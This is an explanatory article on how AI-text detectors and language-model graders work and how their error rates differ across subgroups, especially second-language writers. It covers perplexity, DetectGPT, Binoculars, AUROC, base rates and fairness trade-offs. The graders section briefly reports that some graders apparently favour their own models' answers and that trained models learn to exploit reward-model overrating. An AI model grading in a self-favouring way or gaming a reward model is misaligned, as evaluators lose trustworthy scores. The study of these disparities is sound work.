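# Subgroup error disparities in AI-text detectors and language-model graders

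## What do AI-text detectors and language-model graders do, and what counts as an error?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. A language-model grader is a language model that scores, ranks or labels texts in place of a human reader, and most of those texts are answers from other language models. Developers usually summarize either tool's mistakes in one average figure, which can be low even when the tool does much worse on some texts, such as essays by people writing in a second language, than on others. This difference is called a subgroup error disparity.

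### From an essay to a flag

In September 2025, a teacher in Maryland ran student Ailsa Ostovitz's assignment about the music she listens to through an AI detector. The program returned a 30.76% probability that Ostovitz had used AI, and the teacher docked her grade. Ostovitz said she had written every word, and after meeting with Ostovitz's mother in November, the teacher no longer believed she had used AI, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025).

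Every detector gives a text a score, and a person or a program then flags the text if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The threshold is a choice, separate from the score. John Grady, who teaches literature near Cleveland, looks further into an essay only when GPTZero, a commercial detector, puts the likelihood of AI use above 50%. Under his rule, a score of 30.76% would not have prompted a further look. A threshold, together with the error rates that follow from it, is called an operating point.

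Detector scores do not all measure the same thing. GPTZero's percentage is the likelihood that AI produced the work. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that its software classes as probably AI-generated. Turnitin warns that scores of 20% or lower are less reliable.

### Where the score comes from

Some detectors compute the score from a language model's own probabilities. The basic quantity is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a given model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

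log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens), for a text of L tokens.

Language models tend to produce text of low perplexity, so the simplest detector averages the log-probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens and flags predictable text as machine-written. If the model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to fewer than three equally likely options at each step. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, it is about 14. People also write predictable prose, which is one source of false flags.

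Raw perplexity can also make machine text look human, because the detector doesn't have access to the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Those two words rarely appear together, so the passage's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides a text's log-perplexity by a baseline that measures how unlikely one language model's predictions are under a second, closely related model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

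*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different statistic, probability curvature. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a quicker successor, summarizes the older method in three steps: perturb, score and compare. A small model blanks out and refills short spans of the passage, up to about 15% of the words, and repeats this to make many versions. A language model then computes the log-probability of the original and of each rewrite, and the detector subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's value. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability, so most small changes lower its log-probability and the difference is large. Changes to human text may raise or lower it, so the difference tends toward zero. DetectGPT scales this difference by how much the rewrites' log-probabilities vary and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

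Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect texts of known origin, label them human or machine, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. Emi and Spero (2024) describe their company's classifier in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They began with a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when little machine text was in circulation. For human texts in the training set, they had a language model write a "mirror" with matching content, so that the classifier could not rely on topic alone. They then ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of the pool, added the human texts it wrongly flagged and their mirrors to the training set, and trained it again. GPTZero is now a trained classifier too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes both products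 as neural networks trained on human and machine text.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector processes 100 essays by people and 50 by machines.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it (100) | 2 false positives | 98 correctly passed |
| A machine wrote it (50) | 45 correctly flagged | 5 misses |

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, here 2 out of 100, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of machine texts that it flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The detection rate is also called the true-positive rate, recall or power.

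The chance that a flagged essay was written by a person depends on the share of human essays as well as on the two rates. In the table, 2 of the 47 flags are wrong, about 4%. If people had written 1,000 of the essays and machines had still written 50, the same rates would produce 20 false flags and 45 correct ones, so 31% of flagged essays would be human work. Emi and Spero make this point about a competing detector, whose false-positive rate they measured at 9.24%. They argue that where people write most of the documents, most of the detector's flags would be false.

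A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as flags. GPTZero and Pangram both have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both detectors on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any flag was almost certainly false. When only the "AI" label counted, false-positive rates were very low. When the researchers also counted "mixed" and lowered the confidence required for GPTZero's labels, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. It rose again when they counted applicants instead of essays, since each applicant submits several. At a false-positive rate of 1% per essay, an applicant with four essays would have nearly a 4% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

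Researchers often use AUROC to measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text. Say three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A threshold of 0.65 would flag two of the machine texts and no human texts, while a threshold of 0.35 would flag all three machine texts and wrongly flag one human text.

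AUROC therefore does not measure how a detector performs at the threshold someone actually uses. *MELD* (2026) compared detectors on texts that nobody had altered to evade detection. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.844, and RADAR, another open detector, had 0.819. When each was set to flag 1% of human texts, Binoculars caught 69.5% of machine texts and RADAR caught 48.1%. Hans and colleagues consider AUROC inadequate on its own for this reason, and report detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000.

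In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) instead tested 16 detectors on US school essays with each threshold set where the false-positive rate and the miss rate were about equal. At that threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged roughly 12% of human essays, based on the reported precision and recall. The essays differed from the texts Hans and colleagues used, so the threshold does not explain the whole gap between 0.01% and 12%. Still, readers need to know who set a detector's threshold, and on what texts, to interpret its false-positive rate.

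### From an answer to a grade

Graders came into wide use because human ratings are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of them. In one case from the paper, a user asks how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and requests three examples. One model's answer repeats itself about the money supply. Another, from Vicuna-13B, covers interest rates, inflation and employment. A grader could assess Vicuna's answer in three ways.

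**A grader can score an answer against a rubric.** It receives the question, the answer and a list of criteria. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the grader must write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other rubrics list specific facts, and the grader marks whether the answer contains each one. Developers can also give the grader a correct solution for comparison. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a correct solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

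In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can change the verdict. On pairs that Zheng and colleagues had made deliberately similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped only 65% of the time. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

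A **reward model** is a grader that developers have trained on human preferences, usually pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same reward model. According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), developers mainly use these scores as the target when they train a language model further after its initial training. This shifts the language model toward answers that score well. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) distinguishes reward models from general-purpose models prompted for a score, because only reward models need human preference labels.

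### Counting a grader's errors

When the grade is a plain correct or incorrect, the same kind of table applies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an illustrative grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. On 100 answers, half of them correct by human judgement, it would produce these counts:

| | Grader marks correct | Grader marks incorrect |
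|---|---|---|
| Humans say correct (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Humans say incorrect (50) | 15 | 35 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Both terms come from medical testing. For a detector, sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The grader marks 60 of the 100 answers correct when only 50 are. At the same rates, it would mark 84 correct for a better model that got 90 right. It therefore overstates the weaker model's score, understates the stronger model's, and shrinks a true difference of 40 points to 24.

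When a grader chooses between two answers, neither choice is naturally the "positive" case, so researchers usually report agreement, the share of pairs in which the grader and a human pick the same answer. For numerical ratings, a common measure is signed error, the average of the grader's rating minus the human rating. It measures only a consistent lean toward leniency or harshness, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a grader gives 7, 5 and 9 where people gave 6, 6 and 9, the differences are +1, −1 and 0, so the signed error is zero even though two of the three ratings were off.

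All of these counts need a reference label, the answer treated as correct. For a detector, the label can come from records, such as dates showing that an essay was written before ChatGPT. A grader's reference label is usually a human judgment, and people disagree. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Some of its disagreements with people may therefore not be errors.

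### What a subgroup is

A subgroup is a set of texts that share some property, and a subgroup error rate is one of the rates above, computed within that set. For detectors, the property usually belongs to the writer. Stowe and colleagues worked with 41,743 essays whose records gave each student's gender, race or ethnicity, economic status, and whether the school classed the student as an English-language learner. Because AI-generated texts have no human writer, comparisons between groups of writers nearly always compare false-positive rates, which are computed on human-written texts. Miss rates vary with other properties, such as which language model produced the text. Topic and genre can affect both rates.

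When a grader scores a model's answer, which has no human author, subgroups are defined by the language or dialect the user wrote in, the topic, or the model that produced the answer. When a grader marks student essays, the writer's background can also define subgroups. Zheng and colleagues examined whether graders favour their own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and an early version of Claude gave its own about 25% higher, but the study had too little data to determine whether this was real favouritism.

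### Who relies on these tools, and what an error costs

In a 2025 national survey of US public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them (Fortune, 2026). The Broward County school district in Florida is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, but says its teachers use the results for conversation and feedback, not for grading. A false positive can lower a student's grade, and it can keep affecting the student after the dispute ends. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites whatever they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

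Some editors and clients screen writing in the same way. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, that several detectors had flagged her sample. McGraw believes she lost the job because of this, but the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. Misses also do harm, according to the Authors Guild, which represents writers and warns that readers lose trust in publishers who fail to catch generated work.

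Graders are used mostly by model developers and the outside organisations that test models. Automatic grading, often by a language model, is increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI systems, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. It advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

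A grader's errors first affect a study's conclusions. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, graded one model's answers on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria for a good reply, and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for the same model using a different grader. The project's grader gave a score 6.4 points lower on one part of the test but higher scores on two others. No single correction could fix these differences, so the researchers stopped comparing their scores with published ones. Errors in a reward model also affect the next model, because developers train it on the reward model's scores and it learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

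## How can a low average error rate hide a large gap?

A detector's overall false-positive rate is an average over all the human-written texts it checks, so large groups of writers affect it more than small ones. Suppose a college runs 9,000 human-written essays through a detector, which wrongly flags 90 of them, or 1%. Students in one subgroup wrote 450 of the essays, or 5%. If 54 of the false flags, or 60%, are on their essays, the subgroup's false-positive rate is 12%. The other 36 are spread over 8,550 essays, so everyone else has a rate of about 0.42%. An honest writer in the subgroup is therefore about 28 times as likely to be falsely flagged as one outside it.

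### The weighted average and its bound

The overall rate is the sum, over all subgroups, of each subgroup's share of the human texts multiplied by its own rate:

overall rate = Σ (share of subgroup × rate of subgroup)

In the example, 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.42% = 1%. None of the terms can be negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. This puts a ceiling on what any subgroup can experience:

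rate of subgroup ≤ overall rate ÷ share of subgroup

If the overall false-flag rate is 1%, the rate for a subgroup with 5% of the writers could be as high as 20%. In a set of 9,000 essays, this would happen if all 90 false flags fell on the subgroup's 450 essays. The maximum is 2% for a subgroup with half the writers and 100% for one with 1% of them.

Detector companies often advertise a single error rate. Turnitin reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). GPTZero claims 0.08% on its own benchmark, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). If all the false positives fell on a subgroup with 5% of the writers, that subgroup's rate would be 20% when the average is 1%, and 1.6% when the average is 0.08%. Finding the subgroup's actual rate requires testing the detector on that subgroup's writing.

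The average also changes with the mix of writers. If the subgroup wrote 30% of the essays at another college, the same detector, with the same two rates, would have an overall rate of 3.9%. A statistical guarantee on the overall rate can also hide a gap. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) prove that their screening methods keep the chance of a false alert below a chosen limit for human-written documents as a whole, but they warn that the guarantee does not cover any particular subgroup.

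A subgroup's false-positive rate can also have a floor. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives it from total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so a subgroup's false-positive rate must be at least the detection rate minus the distance between the subgroup's writing and machine writing. With a detection rate of 90% and a distance of 0.78, the subgroup's false-positive rate would be at least 12%. However, nobody knows these distances. Training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart gives only a lower bound on the distance, and calculating the floor requires an upper bound. Garland therefore recommends running the detector on human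 texts from each subgroup and counting the flags.

The same arithmetic applies to detection rates and to graders. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, found that detectors that did well on aggregate measures still had gaps in detection rates for dialectal and informal English.

### How far to trust a flag

The chance that a flag is right depends on the base rate, which is the share of texts that are machine-written. Suppose the college's students also submit 1,000 machine-written essays, making the base rate 10% in both groups, and the detector catches 90% of these essays in each group.

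| | Everyone else | Subgroup | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written essays | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| False flags | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Machine-written essays | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 45% | 91% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. A teacher who knows only the overall figures would expect a flag to be right 91% of the time, but a flag on a student in the subgroup is more likely to be wrong than right.

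The base rate, meaning the share of texts that machines wrote, can matter just as much. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a detector whose flags are right about 16% of the time if machines wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% of the time if they wrote half. When the base rate is low and the detector is poor, even more of the flags are false. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, ran Kazakh passages through public detectors trained on English. One, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of the human passages. If machines had written 5% of the texts, 93% of its flags would have been false.

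### Good ranking with uneven errors

A high AUROC does not rule out a gap like the one in the example. Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves its AUROC unchanged but can push many human texts over a fixed threshold.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the subgroup's curve is centered 1.46 points higher. The college uses a threshold of 2.635 for everyone.

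| | Everyone else | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of human texts | 0 | 1.46 |
| Mean score of machine texts | 3.92 | 5.38 |
| AUROC within the group | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| False-positive rate | 0.42% | 12% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 99.7% |

The detector ranks texts equally well in both groups, yet its false-positive rates are the same 0.42% and 12% as before.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, studied this problem in software that flags toxic comments. One of their remedies is to calculate AUROC across groups, which for a detector would mean comparing the subgroup's human texts with everyone else's machine texts. In the table, this cross-group AUROC is 0.959, lower than the 0.997 within each group. The subgroup's own AUROC would also be 0.959 if machine texts scored the same in both groups,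 so that the detector caught 90% of them in each. Many readers would still call 0.959 a good score. Borkan and colleagues also show that with a smaller shift, even the cross-group AUROC can be perfect. Some threshold would then work for both groups, but the detector may be using a different one.

Ozaman reports a real case of good ranking with a badly placed threshold. mDeBERTa, a multilingual model that Ozaman trained to detect machine-written Kazakh, had an AUROC of 0.998. But at the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. With a threshold set to flag about 1% of full-length human texts, it flagged 1.0% of the short excerpts.

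Default thresholds are a problem in English too. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a benchmark for detectors, in which Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate falls from 47.3% at a threshold of 0.25 to 1.7% at 0.95. A gap between groups is therefore specific to a detector and the threshold it uses.

### Errors that cancel

In the example, machines wrote 1,000 of the college's 10,000 essays, and the detector flags 990. If the college used the flags to estimate the share of AI-written essays, it would get 9.9%, close to the true 10%. But the detector misclassifies 190 essays. It misses 100 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 90 human-written ones, and these errors nearly cancel out in the total.

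The errors no longer cancel out once the college splits the estimate by group. The detector flags 99 of the subgroup's 500 essays, or 19.8%, and 9.4% of other students' essays. The subgroup would appear to use AI about twice as often, though the true share is 10% in both groups. Comparisons of AI use between groups therefore need a check on whether false-positive rates differ. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that, in the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers found no evidence that false-positive rates differed between the two groups, so a real difference in AI use is the more likely explanation.

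A grader's signed errors can cancel out within every group. If a grader gives every lab report one point too many and every personal essay one point too few, its average signed error is zero for any group of students who submit equal numbers of each. A grader can therefore have nearly equal average signed errors for two groups and still misgrade every assignment.

### Gaps at the intersection of two attributes

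Checking one attribute at a time can miss a gap entirely. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and, independently, by gender. A classifier flags only black men and white women, and it flags all of them. Because this amounts to half of each racial group and half of each gender, checking race or gender alone shows no gap, even though the classifier flags every black man and no black women.

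More often, splitting the results by one attribute would make a gap look smaller without hiding it completely. Suppose the subgroup with the 12% rate consists of second-language writers submitting lab reports, and second-language writers as a whole wrote 20% of the human texts. If the rate for everyone outside the subgroup is still 0.42%, the rate for all second-language writers is 3.3%. An audit by language alone would find a gap, but it would understate the rate for those submitting lab reports by nearly a factor of four.

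*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines the best available model for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and finds that its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. The paper's method estimates the highest average error in any group of at least a minimum size, without anyone having to name the groups in advance. An evaluator chooses the attributes that matter and the minimum size, such as 5% of the population. The result is the average error over the worst-off tail of the population. In the college example, the worst-off 5% have a false-positive rate of 12%. The worst-off 10% include an equal number of other writers, so their rate is 6.2%.

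An audit has to limit which groups count. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define a group after seeing the errors, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group it misclassified. They therefore restrict the search to groups an auditor can define from people's attributes. Even then, the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added, and they prove that checking them all is computationally hard in the worst case, but they found practical methods that worked on real data.

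### Why equal error rates and equally trustworthy flags conflict

So far, both groups in the example have had the same base rate. When base rates differ, it can be impossible to treat the groups equally by every reasonable measure.

The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct. If a high-risk rating is equally likely to be right for both groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates (51% for black and 39% for white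 defendants in the data), there must be some imbalance in errors between them.

Her argument needs only a count of the flags. For a detector, let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *v* the share of flags that are right. Out of *N* texts, there are *p* × *d* × *N* correct flags and (1 − *p*) × *f* × *N* false ones. By the definition of *v*, the ratio of false flags to correct flags is (1 − *v*)/*v*. Solving for *f* gives:

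*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

If two groups have the same *v* and *d* but different base rates, their false-positive rates *f* must differ. The only exception is a detector whose flags are always right, because then *f* is zero in both groups.

In the college example, suppose machines wrote 76% of the subgroup's essays instead of 10%, while the false-positive rates stayed at 12% in the subgroup and 0.42% elsewhere. The detector would still catch 90% of machine texts in both groups, and a flag would be right 96% of the time in both. A teacher could trust flags equally, yet honest writers in the subgroup would still be 28 times as likely to be flagged. If the false-positive rate were 1% in both groups instead, flags would be right 99.7% of the time in the subgroup and 91% of the time elsewhere.

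Real base rates may differ enough between groups for this to matter. If the flagged shares in the admissions study were the true shares of applicants using AI, a detector that caught the same share of AI users in both groups, and whose flags were equally likely to be correct in each, would need a false-positive rate 3.6 times as high for international applicants as for domestic ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores, without assuming a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, meaning that machines should have written 70% of the texts in each group that score 0.7. The second is that human texts have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that machine texts do too.

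Call those averages *x* for human texts and *y* for machine texts. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of machine texts in it. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to:

*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

For example, averages of 0.05 for human texts and 0.55 for machine texts are possible only if the base rate is 10%. Two groups can have the same *x* and *y* only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (*x* is 0 and *y* is 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These results apply to human judges as well as software. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) presents a similar impossibility result for AI-text detectors.

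Some gaps are avoidable despite these theorems. In the original college example, both base rates were 10%, so equal false-positive rates and equally trustworthy flags were mathematically possible. The conflict also shrinks as a detector improves. A 3.6-fold gap in false-positive rates matters much less when the rates are 0.01% and 0.036% than when they are 5% and 18%.

### Which gap to report

The measures can conflict, and the choice between them depends on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova considers letting groups differ in their miss rates, their false-positive rates or the share of their flags that are correct, and in some cases prefers to let the share of correct flags differ. In the COMPAS data, if high-risk ratings had stayed equally likely to be correct for both groups, lowering black defendants' false-positive rate to that of white defendants would have meant missing about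 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone.

When a flag can lower a student's grade, the false-positive rate in each group is the most direct measure of harm, because it is the chance that an honest writer in that group is falsely accused. Researchers can measure it by running a detector on essays written before ChatGPT. It is harder to measure the chance that a flagged essay was machine-written, because that depends on the share of all current essays that are machine-written, which few schools know. Teachers still need an estimate of that chance when they decide how to act on a flag, and any estimate they are given should come with the share it assumes.

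The size of a gap depends on how researchers express it. With the bell curves above, raising the threshold from 2.635 to 3.5 would cut the false-positive rates to about 0.02% and 2.1%. The difference would shrink from 11.6 percentage points to about 2, while the ratio would grow from 28 to nearly 90. The change could look like clear progress by the first measure and a clear setback by the second, so a report should give both groups' rates. Weighting a gap by group size can also make it look smaller. Kearns and colleagues multiply the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the share of all texts that are human-written and come from that group. They do this partly because small groups give unreliable estimates. In the college example, this weighting reduces a difference of 11 points to 0.5.

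Interpreting false-positive rates also requires the detection rate, which Garland recommends reporting for each subgroup and type of assignment. In Ozaman's tests on Kazakh, a detector called HC3 RoBERTa showed no gap because its false-positive rate was 0.0% on every kind of human passage, but its detection rate was also 0.0%.

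## Are people writing in a second language flagged more often?

In some tests, detectors have wrongly flagged second-language writers far more often than native speakers. In others, they have wrongly flagged both groups at about the same rate, and in one large test several detectors did worst on native speakers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whose writing the studies compared, which detectors they ran and where they set the threshold.

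### The 2023 TOEFL study

The concern goes back to a small experiment in March 2023. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven off-the-shelf detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and Originality.AI, on 91 TOEFL essays and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The TOEFL is a test of English for non-native speakers, and the researchers collected those essays from a Chinese educational forum. All the essays were written before ChatGPT existed, so any that a detector flagged as AI-generated were false positives.

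On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the US ones. Counting each detector's result on each essay as one check, there were 390 false flags in 637 checks of TOEFL essays and 32 in 616 checks of US essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and only two were flagged by none.

The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers suspected that a limited vocabulary was the cause. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.77%. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the US essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

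The result for the TOEFL essays is the more convincing of the two. ChatGPT had reworked every edited essay, so a flag on one was no longer clearly a mistake. If the detectors had been detecting ChatGPT's involvement, they should have flagged the reworked TOEFL essays more often, but they flagged them far less. For the simplified US essays, the extra flags could reflect the plainer words, ChatGPT's involvement or both.

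Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for review scores. The evidence was much weaker than for the TOEFL essays (p = 0.033), and an author's country only roughly indicates their first language.

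Liang and colleagues described their work as a pilot study and listed its small samples as a limitation, but a gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be a fluke of sample size. The comparison group is a bigger problem. The two sets of writers differed in age, country and assignment as well as first language, and any of these could affect a detector's score. Essays posted on one forum may also differ from those of most TOEFL takers, let alone most second-language writers. The detectors have changed too. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and GPTZero has since become a trained classifier. The 61% figure describes those tools in March 2023 and can't be taken as the error rate of a detector in use today.

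### Detectors trained on test-takers' essays

Researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL, reached the opposite result with their own detectors. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, used 10,000 essays by test-takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, each answering one of 50 writing questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The detectors combined writing measures from ETS's essay-scoring software with perplexity under GPT-2. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, report that the best detector classified nearly 100% of the held-out essays correctly and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

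This study is much larger than the one on TOEFL essays, and all its writers were taking the same test. It also shows that a detector can use perplexity without being biased against second-language writers, at least when it combines perplexity with other features. But when a detector makes almost no errors, its error rates can't differ much between large groups, and few detectors work under such favourable conditions.

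Zu and colleagues, also at ETS, studied essays more comparable to the TOEFL essays in the 2023 study. They took responses to 20 questions on an English proficiency test, which asked for at least 100 words in ten minutes, and built eight detectors. Out of 1,000 human essays not used to build them, the best detector wrongly flagged one and the worst flagged 41. The researchers did not compare test-takers by first language, but people who sit an English proficiency test are presumably mostly second-language writers. These false-positive rates of 0.1% to 4.1% mean that detectors do not inevitably misclassify short second-language writing as machine-written.

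The detectors had a large advantage because they had been trained on other people's answers to the same 20 questions. A teacher's detector has rarely been trained on hundreds of human answers to that teacher's assignment. Hao (2026), who worked on the GRE study, argues in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that carefully developed detectors need not be biased and that calls to ban them overreact to a small dataset. But Hao also warns that detectors become less reliable on writing unlike their training data, and that some may have unequal error rates for second-language writers. The ETS results are good evidence that a fair detector is possible for a standardised test, but a school can't use them to judge whether the product it has bought is fair.

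### Learners and native speakers answering the same questions

*Who Writes What* comes closer to isolating language background, because all of its writers answered the same two questions: whether restaurants should ban smoking, and whether part-time jobs are important for students. The essays came from ICNALE, a collection of writing by learners of English in Asia and some native speakers. The 2,569 writers, 73 of them native speakers, each contributed two essays. Twelve language models then wrote an equal number of essays each, imitating writers of each background. The researchers ran ten detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 5% of all the human essays.

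English proficiency had a statistically significant effect on accuracy for all ten detectors. Seven of them were least accurate on the native-speaker group.

Accuracy here covers human and machine essays together, so a low figure could come from missed machine essays as well as false flags. For some detectors, the detailed results allow an estimate of the false-positive rate. In the native-speaker group, Binoculars had the same accuracy, 87.5%, against five of the twelve language models. A ceiling like this suggests that it caught all the machine essays and its errors were all false flags. Since half the essays in each comparison were human, an overall error rate of 12.5% would mean that it flagged 25% of the human ones. The estimates below apply this calculation to each detector's best result in each group. Proficiency levels are from the Common European Framework of Reference, where A2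 is elementary and B2 is upper intermediate.

| Writers | Number | Binoculars, estimated false-positive rate | Fast-DetectGPT, estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 470 | 2% | 7% |
| B1, lower half | 914 | 4% | 5% |
| B1, upper half | 881 | 5% | 4% |
| B2 | 231 | 8% | 4% |
| Native speakers | 73 | 25% | 15% |

Weighted by group size, both columns average about 5%. This matches the threshold the researchers set, which suggests the estimates are close. The same method gives a rate of about 49% for native speakers with GLTR, an older detector based on how highly GPT-2 ranks each word in a text.

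The figures for native speakers come from only 146 essays, so they could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to reverse the order. Binoculars' false-positive rate rises steadily with proficiency. With Fast-DetectGPT, the weakest learners have a higher rate than the intermediate ones, though it is still about half that of native speakers. A study that put all the learners into one group would miss these differences.

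The mix of essays also affects these numbers. Learners wrote 97% of the human essays, so the 5% threshold was based almost entirely on their writing. A different threshold would change the size of the gap, but it would probably not make Binoculars flag learners more often than native speakers, since the native speakers' essays tended to score closer to machine text.

### Second-language writing in Czech

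Nearly all this research concerns English, and the pattern may not carry over to other languages. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison for Czech and found that texts by non-native speakers did not have lower perplexity than those by native speakers. They also found no systematic bias against non-native writers in detectors from three families, and showed that current detectors can work well without relying on perplexity.

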